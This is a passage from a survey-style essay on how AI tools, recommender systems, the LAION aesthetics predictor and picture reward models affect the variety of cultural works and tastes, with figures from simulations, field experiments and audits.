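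Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools that were of little use in their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is farther south and has a similar maritime climate, had bows, fishing nets, bone tools and sewn clothing. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested the model with more conservative assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn, and found that its results largely held.

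If everyone in the neutral model copied one person, almost all variety would disappear in a single round. Henrich's learners do all copy one person, but they copy imperfectly, which creates new variation each time. That variation lets some learners improve on the original, but if the copies become too similar, no one will.

### When AI makes copies better and more alike

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend Henrich's model to the use of AI. They assume that AI reduces both the typical copying loss, $\alpha$, and the spread of results, $\beta$. In the model, both fall more when people use AI as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work, than when they use it as a complement, getting suggestions but doing most of the work themselves.

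In one comparison, complementary use cuts $\alpha$ by 20 percent and $\beta$ by 5 percent, while substitution halves both. The table applies Henrich's formula to the starting values, which are a population of 1,000, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Use of AI | Average skill relative to the person copied | Gain per round if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
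| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Someone who uses AI as a substitute does best on average in any round, but a population that does so improves half as fast. In the simulations, the group that started with some complementary users overtook, after 18 generations, the group that started with some substitute users.

People in the model can also switch strategies, and they are more likely to copy the strategy of someone with greater skill. In a mixed population, substitution takes over. Everyone learns from the same best person, so people who use substitution benefit from others' lucky discoveries while losing less skill in copying. As more people switch to substitution, fewer of those discoveries occur.

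Group selection, in which a group's habits spread because the group does well and members of other groups imitate it, can prevent this. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups with different starting strategies. When 85 percent of encounters were within a person's own group, complementary use spread to all three. Without groups, substitution won. In another 100 runs with different settings, complementary use spread only when more than about 90 percent of encounters were within groups. The groups must be separate enough for complementary use, the slower strategy, to show its advantage before substitution reaches everyone.

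With the reductions in the table and 1,000 people, substitution is better in the long run if $\alpha/\beta$ is greater than about 11, as it might be for a skill that is very hard to learn and in which most learners make the same mistakes. At that point, though, skill is declining whichever strategy people use. The formula also implies that losing spread does more harm in a larger population, because $\beta$ is multiplied by $\ln N$. The simulations show the same effect, although a remark in the paper's supplement suggests the opposite.

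The model assumes the size of AI's effects. Zhong and colleagues cite short experiments in which AI made people's work more similar, but say that researchers still need to test its long-term effect on learning. They also acknowledge that Henrich's original model has little quantitative validation. The model also assumes that everyone can recognize the best performance, which is reasonable for a fishhook but less so for an abstract painting, where taste is mostly private. The model is therefore better evidence about how people could lose a skill than about how their tastes could converge.

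### Machines as new sources

In Zhong and colleagues' model, AI never discovers anything for people to copy. *Machine culture* (2023), by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, treats machines as participants in culture, able to generate, select and pass on ideas. Youngblood and colleagues cite its observation that machines can combine far more material than any one person could know.

Under neutral copying, a population of 1,000 with an invention rate of 0.001 has an effective number of 3. If machines add four new variants for every 1,000 acts of copying, the total rate rises to 0.005 and the effective number returns to 11. These additions have to differ from one another, because a machine that gave everyone the same surprising idea would soon make that idea common.

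Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty (how much a work differs from earlier ones) from diversity (how much the works in a set differ from each other). They describe an experiment in which machines added novelty that lasted. The first generation of a group included three AI agents that had learned a counterintuitive way to solve a problem. Only one person in 600 found this method on their own, yet it spread and survived through four later generations made up entirely of people.

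Evidence on diversity is more limited. In an experiment where participants repeatedly selected and rewrote one another's stories, AI-only groups began with the most varied stories, but mixed groups of people and AI agents overtook them. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots. In another experiment, on searching for good solutions, AI-only groups settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds, and mixed groups kept more variety. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that mixed groups can be more varied than groups of only people or only AI agents. But both results compare mixed groups with AI-only groups, so they don't show that adding AI makes a human group more varied.

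In the board game Go, professionals departed from familiar openings earlier and more often after the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Viewed across four centuries of recorded games, however, the disruption was modest and brief. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Openings were most varied when the number of players was intermediate. Youngblood and colleagues caution that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate AI's effect from that of the networks through which people encounter it.

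## What recommender systems did to variety, 2006 to 2026

A recommender system predicts which songs, films or products a person will want and shows that person its picks. Before image generators existed, some critics worried that recommenders would lead everyone to the same few hits, while others feared that people would settle into narrow interests and have little in common. Researchers have been able to test both fears on real customers, because a company can show recommendations to some and withhold them from others.

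### The same songs in eight worlds

Many recommenders use information about what other people chose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) isolated the effect of that information in the Music Lab experiment. On the experiment's website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

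The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has nearly all of them. A higher coefficient means less variety in what people consume. Downloads were more unequal in every world with visible download counts than among people who chose independently. Inequality grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed by popularity instead of scattered over a grid.

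The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The independent group's most downloaded songs rarely did badly in the other worlds, and its least downloaded songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. People agreed more within each world, but the hits differed from world to world. A taste model trained on one world's downloads would learn partly what people liked and partly which songs happened to get an early lead.

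Music Lab had no personalized recommendations, since everyone in a world saw the same counts. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have marketing and critics.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Personalized recommendations can increase the variety each person consumes while reducing variety across the group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four people and four works. At first each person consumes a different work, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four people to consume both A and B, and nobody consumes C or D any more. The effective number of works rises from 1 to 2 for each person but falls from 4 to 2 for the group.

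Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, showed how this could happen. They began with a simple model of two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability $p$. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the suggestion with probability $r$. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

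$$p(1-r) + r \ \text{ if white leads}, \qquad p(1-r) \ \text{ if black leads}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.5. While white leads, the next customer buys it with probability 0.85. If black gets ahead, the probability falls to 0.35. White's share eventually settles at 85 percent in about 73 percent of cases and at 35 percent in the rest. So black sometimes wins 65 percent of the market, although most customers would have chosen white on their own. For two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance between either product's share and one half. On average it rises from 0.20 without recommendations to about 0.30 with them.

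Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. The recommenders were collaborative filters like those in commercial use, which suggest what similar customers have bought. A basic version suggested the product most popular among similar customers. Another gave less weight to products popular with everybody, so that customers would hear about things they didn't already know.

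| | Gini coefficient of all sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Basic collaborative filter | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Filter that discounts popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

With the discounting filter, each customer bought more kinds of product while total sales became more concentrated, because similar customers discovered the same things. This happened on average, but sales became more varied in 16 percent of the runs. A collaborative filter also cannot suggest a product that nobody has bought, even if it would suit someone well.

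The result depended on how strongly the recommendations influenced people. In the runs shown above, a recommendation made customers aware of a product and also more likely to choose it over others they knew. When it only made them aware of the product, the discounting filter made sales slightly more varied.

### Experiments on real customers

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested these predictions with data from a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer split 1,138,238 visitors to its Canadian website into three groups. About a tenth saw products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, another tenth saw products that people who bought the item had also bought, and the rest saw neither.

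Both kinds of recommendation concentrated total sales, but those based on purchases had the larger effect. Among visitors who saw purchase-based recommendations, the most popular of the retailer's narrow product categories accounted for 5.6 percent of purchases, compared with 2.2 percent among visitors who saw no recommendations. The top five categories accounted for 14.5 percent, compared with 10 percent.

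The variety of each person's purchases did not clearly change. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, which left little variety to measure. But film sales followed the pattern of the four-person example. Individuals bought from a wider range of genres, while total sales became more concentrated. Comedy was the leading genre with purchase-based recommendations, and its share was 11 percentage points larger than that of action, the leading genre without recommendations.

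Unpopular products sold more than before, but popular products gained more, so the unpopular ones lost market share. If a product goes from 10 sales out of 100 to 11 out of 120, its maker is better off even though its share has fallen from 10 to about 9 percent. A higher Gini coefficient therefore doesn't mean that fewer people are finding unusual works.

An experiment at Spotify had nearly the opposite result. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, some saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music history. Others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

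Personalization increased podcast streaming by 28.9 percent and made listeners differ more from one another, raising variety across the group by 6 percent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, each person's range of categories was about 12 percent narrower, measured by Shannon entropy. Holtz and colleagues caution that the 12 percent figure isn't a causal effect, because personalization also changed which people streamed podcasts.

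The Spotify researchers attribute the conflict with the retail experiment to differences in the measures, algorithms and settings. The control groups also differed, since the retailer's saw no recommendations and Spotify's saw popular podcasts. Fleder and Hosanagar had found in their simulation that the choice of baseline could reverse whether recommendations appeared to increase or reduce variety. Their basic collaborative filter concentrated sales more than no recommendations did, but less than a list of the five best sellers, which produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85. Personalization can therefore increase variety when it replaces a hit list and reduce it when it replaces people's own searching.

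### Training on choices the system has shaped

Both experiments lasted two weeks, but companies use recommenders for years and keep retraining them on what users choose. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens when earlier recommendations have already influenced those choices.

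They gave each of 100 simulated users fixed preferences and added ten new items in every round. Every item had a true value for each user, who could perceive on average 98 percent of it before choosing. The recommender ranked the items, and the user chose the one with the greatest appeal, which depended on its position $n$ in the list:

$$\text{appeal} = \text{perceived value} \times n^{-0.8}$$

Under this formula, a user picks the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it seems more than six times as valuable. Users therefore sometimes choose an item because it ranks high, and the recommender's next round of training counts that choice as a preference. Similar items then rank higher for that user and for others with similar histories. Chaney and colleagues use the term "algorithmic confounding" for this mixing of users' preferences with the system's influence.

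The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. They then subtracted the same pair's score under an ideal recommender, which ranked items by their true value to each user, because people with similar preferences would choose some of the same items anyway.

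When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. With retraining in every round, all four realistic recommenders kept making users more alike, without a corresponding gain in value to users. Among randomly paired users, recommending whatever was popular overall had the largest effect, and matching items' attributes to a user's past choices had the smallest. Users who received less value generally made choices more like those of their closest match.

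The baseline is an ideal that no company can offer, so the simulation does not show that people would be better off without recommenders. Nor does it show that tastes converge, because the simulated preferences never change. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to account for what the system had shown people could reduce likeness and increase value together. Retraining need not have the same effect if developers make this correction.

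### What listening data show

Field data on music listening do not settle whether the simulation is right. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined 28 days of listening by more than 100 million users. They computed an embedding for each song from the playlists it appeared in, then measured how close each person's songs were to the average embedding of that person's listening. This measure counts a funk song and a Gregorian chant as more varied than two Beatles songs, whereas entropy over individual songs does not.

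Anderson and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of users, listening chosen by Spotify, including personalized playlists and automated radio, was less varied than listening they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year tended to move away from the service's selections. But people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, so the data don't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. The study measured the variety in each person's listening, not the similarity between listeners.

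*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) compared how similar users of a music recommendation service were to one another before and after they started receiving recommendations, and tracked a control group over the same period. After receiving recommendations, users explored more widely and had more purchases in common.

Part of the increase came from users buying more music. If two people each pick ten songs at random from the same 100, they will have one in common on average. If they each pick 20, they will have four in common. But even after the researchers adjusted for volume, users bought a more similar mix of music. Hosanagar and colleagues presented this as evidence against the fear that recommenders fragment audiences. It is also evidence that what people consume converged, though weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

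Research on music platforms has since become more comparative, as Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) observe in *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*. For example, *Follow the guides* compares algorithmic recommendations with editors' recommendations and reports that the two may push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. It also compares people's listening with popular French radio stations, which usually repeated songs more than listeners did but often played more songs by less popular artists.

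| Study | Kind of evidence | Compared with | Each person's range | People as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | Simulation | No recommendations | Narrower or wider, depending on the filter | More concentrated |
| Chaney and colleagues | Simulation | Ideal recommendations | Not measured | More alike |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Randomized field experiment | No recommendations | No clear change overall, wider for films | More concentrated |
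| Holtz and colleagues | Randomized field experiment | Popular podcasts | Narrower, but not shown to be causal | More varied |
| Hosanagar and colleagues | Observational field data | Users without recommendations | Wider | More alike |
| Anderson and colleagues | Observational field data | Self-chosen listening | Narrower | Not measured |

### From choosing works to making them

A recommender chooses among existing works, so customers in the retail experiment could still search for an unpopular film that the recommendation panel never showed. Training a generator changes which works it is likely to make. If reward training makes a style rare in its output, users can't find the missing pictures in a catalog, although they may still be able to get that style by asking for it.

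Recommenders can also affect supply, but less directly. Chaney and colleagues point out that Amazon and Netflix had started producing work based on data about their customers' behavior. A company still has to decide to commission such work, whereas reward training changes a generator's output immediately.

Some causes of concentration in recommender systems don't apply to taste models. A collaborative filter needs a record of purchases or ratings, which puts new works at a disadvantage. A taste model can score a picture that nobody has seen, although it may still give unfamiliar styles low scores.

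A generator may also lack the personalization that allowed Spotify's listeners to diverge. If a developer trains it with one reward model for everyone, the reward resembles a popularity list more than a personal recommendation. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, popularity lists made users most alike. Differences in users' prompts make the generator's output more varied.

The feedback problem affects image generators as well as recommender systems. People who vote on generated pictures can choose only among the ones they are shown. If all the candidates have the same glossy finish, the votes can't show that people would have preferred something plainer. A reward model trained on those votes can then favor the same finish in the next generator. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, ten new items arrived in every round regardless of what the recommender did. When a generator supplies the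 new items, that outside source of variety exists only if people keep adding work made in other ways.

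## The LAION aesthetics predictor, 2022

LAION is a nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded in 2021 to publish open datasets and models. Its LAION-5B collection pairs 5.86 billion web pictures with the text describing them on their pages. Nobody had rated these pictures, so Schuhmann trained a model on about 430,000 other pictures that people had rated, then used it to score the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pictures with English captions. Developers adopted both the scored pictures and the model.

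### A single weighted sum

The predictor's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, $e_i$, in a picture's CLIP embedding:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{768} w_i e_i$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that the scores come close to people's ratings. The released model is a small network of five layers, but each layer only multiplies and adds, so together they are equivalent to one weighted sum.

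A network can learn more complicated patterns if it has a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Schuhmann tried such networks, and they predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He still chose the linear version because "in our subjective view" it ranked the LAION-5B pictures best. Taylor and colleagues found an unlisted YouTube video in which he says he decided by "visual inspection".

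He had some reason to judge the models by looking at their results, since a model can predict the ratings of contest photographs well and still rank web pictures badly, and he had no ratings of LAION-5B images to test them on. But this meant he used his own taste to choose between models that had learned from other people's.

The weighted sum also limits what the predictor can learn, because a given change in the embedding changes the score of every picture by the same amount. Soft focus may improve a portrait but ruin a map, and the predictor can reflect that difference only if CLIP already represents soft focus differently in the two.

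An earlier version was trained on only about 4,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures. After looking at samples of its results, LAION concluded that pictures scoring below 5 were of limited use for training picture generators. About 43 percent of the English-captioned pictures scored above 5 with that version, compared with about 25 percent with the second. The number scoring above 6 fell from about 326 million with the earlier version to 12 million with the second. A cutoff can therefore be interpreted only if the predictor version is known.

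### Whose ratings it learned from

The second version, which became the standard one, learned from three sets of rated pictures. The figures come from Taylor and colleagues.

| Training set | Pictures | Share of pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 210 | Members of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
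| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

The pictures in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions are AI-generated. Users of a bot on the chat service Discord wrote the prompts and rated the results, and the 50 most active of them supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings. The bot's creator, John David Pressman, warned that their feedback would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". LAION collected the logo ratings to help the predictor judge pictures that contain text.

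Schuhmann included each set once, again because he liked the results best that way. A generated picture that one person had rated counted as much as a photograph with 210 votes. At least half the pictures in the two smaller sets had only one rating, so at least a fifth of all the training scores were each one person's rating. A very active rater's tastes do not average out over thousands of pictures. The scores also had different meanings, because the AVA voters were judging how well a photograph suited a contest theme.

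LAION knew that the ratings were a weak point. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) called the three sets "limited". hlky had retrained the predictor with a newer CLIP model, but on the same ratings. The two announced that the Stable Horde, a volunteer network that generates pictures for free, would collect millions more ratings by giving people who rated pictures priority in its queue. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model by January 2026.

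Critics disagree about the remedy. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna objects that most raters were already interested in synthetic images, and calls for ratings from the Global South and from people who don't use image generators or even computers. Taylor and colleagues would replace the universal score with separate measures of describable properties, such as photorealism, so that developers have to say which ones they favor.

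### How developers used the scores

LAION published lists of the pictures that passed six different cutoffs.

| Minimum score | Pictures | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 removes 98 percent of the remaining pictures, so the choice of cutoff matters a great deal.

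Stable Diffusion's developers used the lower cutoffs, but not from the start. *EVALALIGN* (2024) summarizes the training history. The developers trained version 1.1 for 431,000 steps without an aesthetic cutoff. They then continued training it on pictures that scored above 5, met a minimum size and had a low probability of a watermark. Version 1.4 had another 740,000 steps of this training. For version 2, they started from scratch with a cutoff of 4.5. Version 1.4 had therefore learned from many pictures that the aesthetic filter would have removed, although the later training could have made such pictures less likely to appear in its output.

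Researchers commonly use the 6.5 list to adapt existing generators and test training methods. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still cites a copy of it. Companies have applied the predictor to private collections, including data for the generator PixArt-Σ.

Others use it to grade images. *Enhancing Image Aesthetics with Dual-Conditioned Diffusion Models Guided by Multimodal Perception* (2026) calls the LAION predictors "mainstream" and reports their average scores for edited pictures. Taylor and colleagues mention that a study of attacks on generators measured quality as the percentage of outputs scoring above 6.5.

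Not every aesthetic filter uses this model. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes quality models that the company developed for its own data. *Aesthetic Predictor V2.5*, by the developer discus0434, is a successor that uses a different embedding and covers more kinds of picture, such as illustrations. Its scores use a different scale, on which 5.5 counts as excellent. Evidence about the LAION predictor therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every developer who filters by aesthetics.

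### Captions and sources of high-scoring pictures

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor in 2026, mostly by comparing pictures that score at least 6.5 with those that don't. They began with the 1.2 billion pictures on LAION's longest list. The 25 most common websites supplied 36 percent of that list but 52 percent of the pictures scoring 6.5 or more. Shops and stock-photo agencies were prominent on the full list, while the top sources of the higher-scoring pictures included more sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

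For captions, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often two things occur together divided by how often they would by chance. It is positive if a term is more common among the high-scoring pictures than in the whole list, and 0 if it is equally common. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest value and appeared most often, in 15,706 captions of pictures scoring 6.5 or above. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common than chance would predict, while terms for Christians, Hindus and Buddhists were more common.

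Some of these results rest on very few captions. "Lesbian" appeared in the captions of 20 high-scoring pictures and "transgender" in nine. Terms for Latino people had the same value as "white", −0.95, but appeared in 26 captions, compared with 9,617 for "white". The search for "white" would also have matched captions mentioning white dresses or white walls.

Captions also do not show what caused a high score. If pictures captioned "woman" are more often carefully lit portraits, the predictor could score them higher without responding to gender. The effect on the training set would be the same, but a correction aimed at gender might not work.

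### What happened to museum pictures

The researchers next scored 249,351 public-domain pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

None of the pictures that scored 6.5 or higher came from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If the 32,514 pictures from these departments had reached that score at the same rate as the whole collection, about 23 would have done so. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in the results, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, western tastes.

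They also point out that it may favor flat, figurative pictures over photographs of objects. Their own figures allow a rough comparison.

| Museum department | Pictures | Median score | Scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
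| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

African, ancient American and Oceanian art had a median score about a point below that of European paintings, but almost the same as that of European sculpture and decorative arts. None of the department's 6,191 pictures scored 6 or more, but this is weak evidence of a separate bias, because only about two would have done so at the rate for European sculpture and decorative arts. Islamic art reached 6 more often than those European objects did. Greek and Roman art, long central to western ideas of beauty, had the lowest median of any department.

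The difference between flat pictures and photographed objects therefore seems to explain much of the pattern, though a cultural bias could also contribute. A better test would compare paintings with paintings, for example Persian miniatures with European works of similar size, photographed in the same way. Whatever the cause, a high cutoff removes most of the art of a culture that museums represent mainly through objects.

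### Realism and abstraction

Medium is less likely to explain the results on WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 artworks, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The percentages below are calculated from the audit's counts.

| Style | Median score | Scoring 6 or more | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 5.87 | 39% | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 38% | 4.9% |
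| Cubism | 5.50 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Abstract expressionism | 4.96 | 0.3% | 0% |

Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 percent of WikiArt but 73 percent of the works scoring 6.5 or more. Two painters of French street scenes, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, together account for about 16 percent of the high-scoring works. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 376 of their 384 pictures, one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

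These differences matter more at higher cutoffs. At 6, realist works pass about four times as often as cubist ones and about 150 times as often as abstract expressionist ones. At 5, the cutoff for the first Stable Diffusion, more than half of the cubist works and almost half of the abstract expressionist ones would pass, judging by the medians. So a developer who adopts the 6.5 list for an image generator gets a much narrower range of art than Stable Diffusion's developers did.

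The main disagreement among the art raters in Higashi's reanalysis was also over abstract versus figurative work. If a filter consistently scores abstract work lower, its scores match the preference of one side but are presented as a measure of quality.

### Different pictures, different biases

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. That fits the low scores for abstract art, but not the high scores for woodblock prints and impressionist paintings. Recognizable subjects may raise an image's score more than photographic accuracy does.

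Tests on other pictures make the photorealism label look even less accurate. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on the company's image generator, describes disproportionately high LAION scores for anime and casual snapshots. The report gives only a few chosen examples, which are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

*BlendFusion* (2026) reports that COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, averaged 5.79 on the LAION predictor, while a large sample of web pictures averaged 4.75. Computer-rendered scenes averaged 4.52, even when their shapes and contents were sound. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports low aesthetic scores for pictures with much text and little color, and high scores for artistic or professional-looking pictures with a clear main subject.

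Baidu also compared four predictors on 1,000 pictures, about half of them photographs and almost a quarter illustrations or anime. Annotators trained in art, design or photography, many at Chinese institutions, chose the more attractive picture in each pair. The pairs came from a Swiss-system tournament, which matches pictures with similar records so far, and each picture ended up in one of ten tiers. Baidu then calculated the rank correlation between the tiers and each predictor's scores. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

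| Predictor | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|
| LAION | 0.29 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 |
| Baidu's own | 0.74 |

The comparison favors Baidu's model, which was trained on ratings Baidu had collected in the same way. Annotators also had to pass an aesthetic test first, which probably made them agree more. The low LAION figure shows that its scores poorly predict what this group likes, but it doesn't show that the group is right.

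Baidu found a different bias in ArtiMuse and UniPercept, which gave very high scores to black-and-white photographs. Developers who filter with different predictors could therefore bias their generators in different ways, unlike developers who all use LAION's. But one predictor can also be built from another, as Baidu did when it made its own by training ArtiMuse further.

### Training with and without filters

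An audit can show which pictures a filter keeps, but not what a generator trained on them will produce. A generator might produce abstract paintings on request after training on a few thousand of them, or rarely produce them even after training on millions. Several teams have trained the same generator on differently filtered data, but they changed more than the aesthetic cutoff.

In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), researchers trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on a collection of one billion pictures and on a subset of 250 million that excluded low-scoring, duplicate, small and sexually explicit ones. The filtering raised the average aesthetic score of the training pictures from 5.00 to 5.33, but that of the generated pictures only from 5.07 to 5.20. Both models followed prompts about equally well.

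The number of different nouns in the captions fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million. Any set of 250 million captions would probably have shown much of that decline, because smaller samples contain fewer rare words. The researchers acknowledge that filtering removed rare material, but argue that enough common knowledge remained. They do not report how varied the generated pictures were.

*LACON* tested six levels of filtering on 110 million pictures, using the successor predictor and measures of watermarks, sharpness, detail and brightness. One test, GenEval, checks whether generated pictures have the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

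| Share of pictures kept | Minimum aesthetic score | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 64.5 |
| 65% | 3.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 67.5 |
| 100% | None | 67.0 |

Moderate filtering helped slightly, but severe filtering clearly did harm. Repetition may have caused part of the harm, because with the reported number of training steps, the generator would have seen each picture about 56 times in the smallest set and about three times in the full one. The researchers also show a few rare subjects, including a morpho butterfly and mineral terraces, that the generator drew worse after training on the 65 percent set than after training on the full set with quality labels. The labels also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing pictures.

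*Alchemist* (2025) reports a similar problem with other aesthetic and quality models. Very strict cutoffs skewed the content of a small training set, and generators trained on it followed prompts less well.

A filter can weaken a generator's ability to render text even if it doesn't score beauty. In an experiment for the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the developers excluded pictures with extreme shapes, brightness or color saturation, little detail, large watermarks or a low "natural" score, leaving 43 percent of 1.18 billion pictures. A generator trained on these scored 0.118 for rendering text, compared with 0.524 for one trained on the full set. Each generator was trained only once, but the loss was large enough that the developers dropped the filter and instead described flaws such as watermarks in the captions.

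Baidu kept aesthetic scoring but first sorted its pictures into 10,000 categories. Within each category, higher-scoring pictures appeared more often in training, so a sculpture could be compared with other sculptures instead of with landscape paintings. Baidu also gave more weight to categories with higher overall scores, so sculpture's share of the training data could still shrink if the predictor scored it too low.

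## What picture reward models prefer, 2023 to 2026

Reward models take the prompt into account, unlike the LAION predictor. From 2023, researchers trained them on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Two studies from 2026 found that several of these models often favor conventionally beautiful pictures over ones that match the prompt.

### From choices to a score

Most of these models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the gap between two pictures' scores into the chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. For example, if a reward model scores two pictures of a bicycle 2.0 and 1.5, the formula predicts that 62 percent of people will choose the first. Each time a rater chooses the first, training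 widens the gap in proportion to 0.38, the predicted chance of the other choice, and each time a rater chooses the second, it narrows the gap in proportion to 0.62. If 62 percent of raters choose the first picture, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 0.5. If 80 percent do, the gap grows to about 1.4, where the formula's prediction is also 80 percent.

The gap therefore reflects how evenly people were divided. Because only gaps matter, a score of 10 from one reward model can't be compared with a 10 from another.

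### Five reward models and their raters

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed *ImageReward*, one of the first of these models, using an annotation company whose raters ranked four to nine pictures for each prompt. They told raters to consider whether a picture matched the prompt, looked right and was harmless. Their guidelines counted pictures that cause "psychological discomfort" as harmful, and usually put harmlessness and realism above matching the prompt. A rater following them could rank a mild picture above a disturbing one even if the user had asked for horror.

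Xu and colleagues also count stylistic departures from "average or mainstream human preference" as faults to correct. But two raters agreed on only about 65 percent of pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a single reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore on the choices of people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Users of a website the researchers built wrote prompts and repeatedly chose between two pictures or declared a tie. PickScore predicted 70.5 percent of new choices, compared with 68.0 percent for the researchers' friends and colleagues, who saw the prompt but didn't know what its writer had in mind. Random guessing would have scored 56.8 percent under the same rules, which gave half a point for some ties. The researchers noticed that PickScore often chose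 prettier pictures than CLIP did, sometimes ones that followed the prompt less closely.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors without special training in art to rank pictures for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2). Only one person ranked each group of training pictures, so the training data don't record disagreement. Ten people ranked each group in the test set. They agreed 65 percent of the time when comparing pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion, but 93 percent of the time when comparing the newer version with GLIDE, a much weaker generator.

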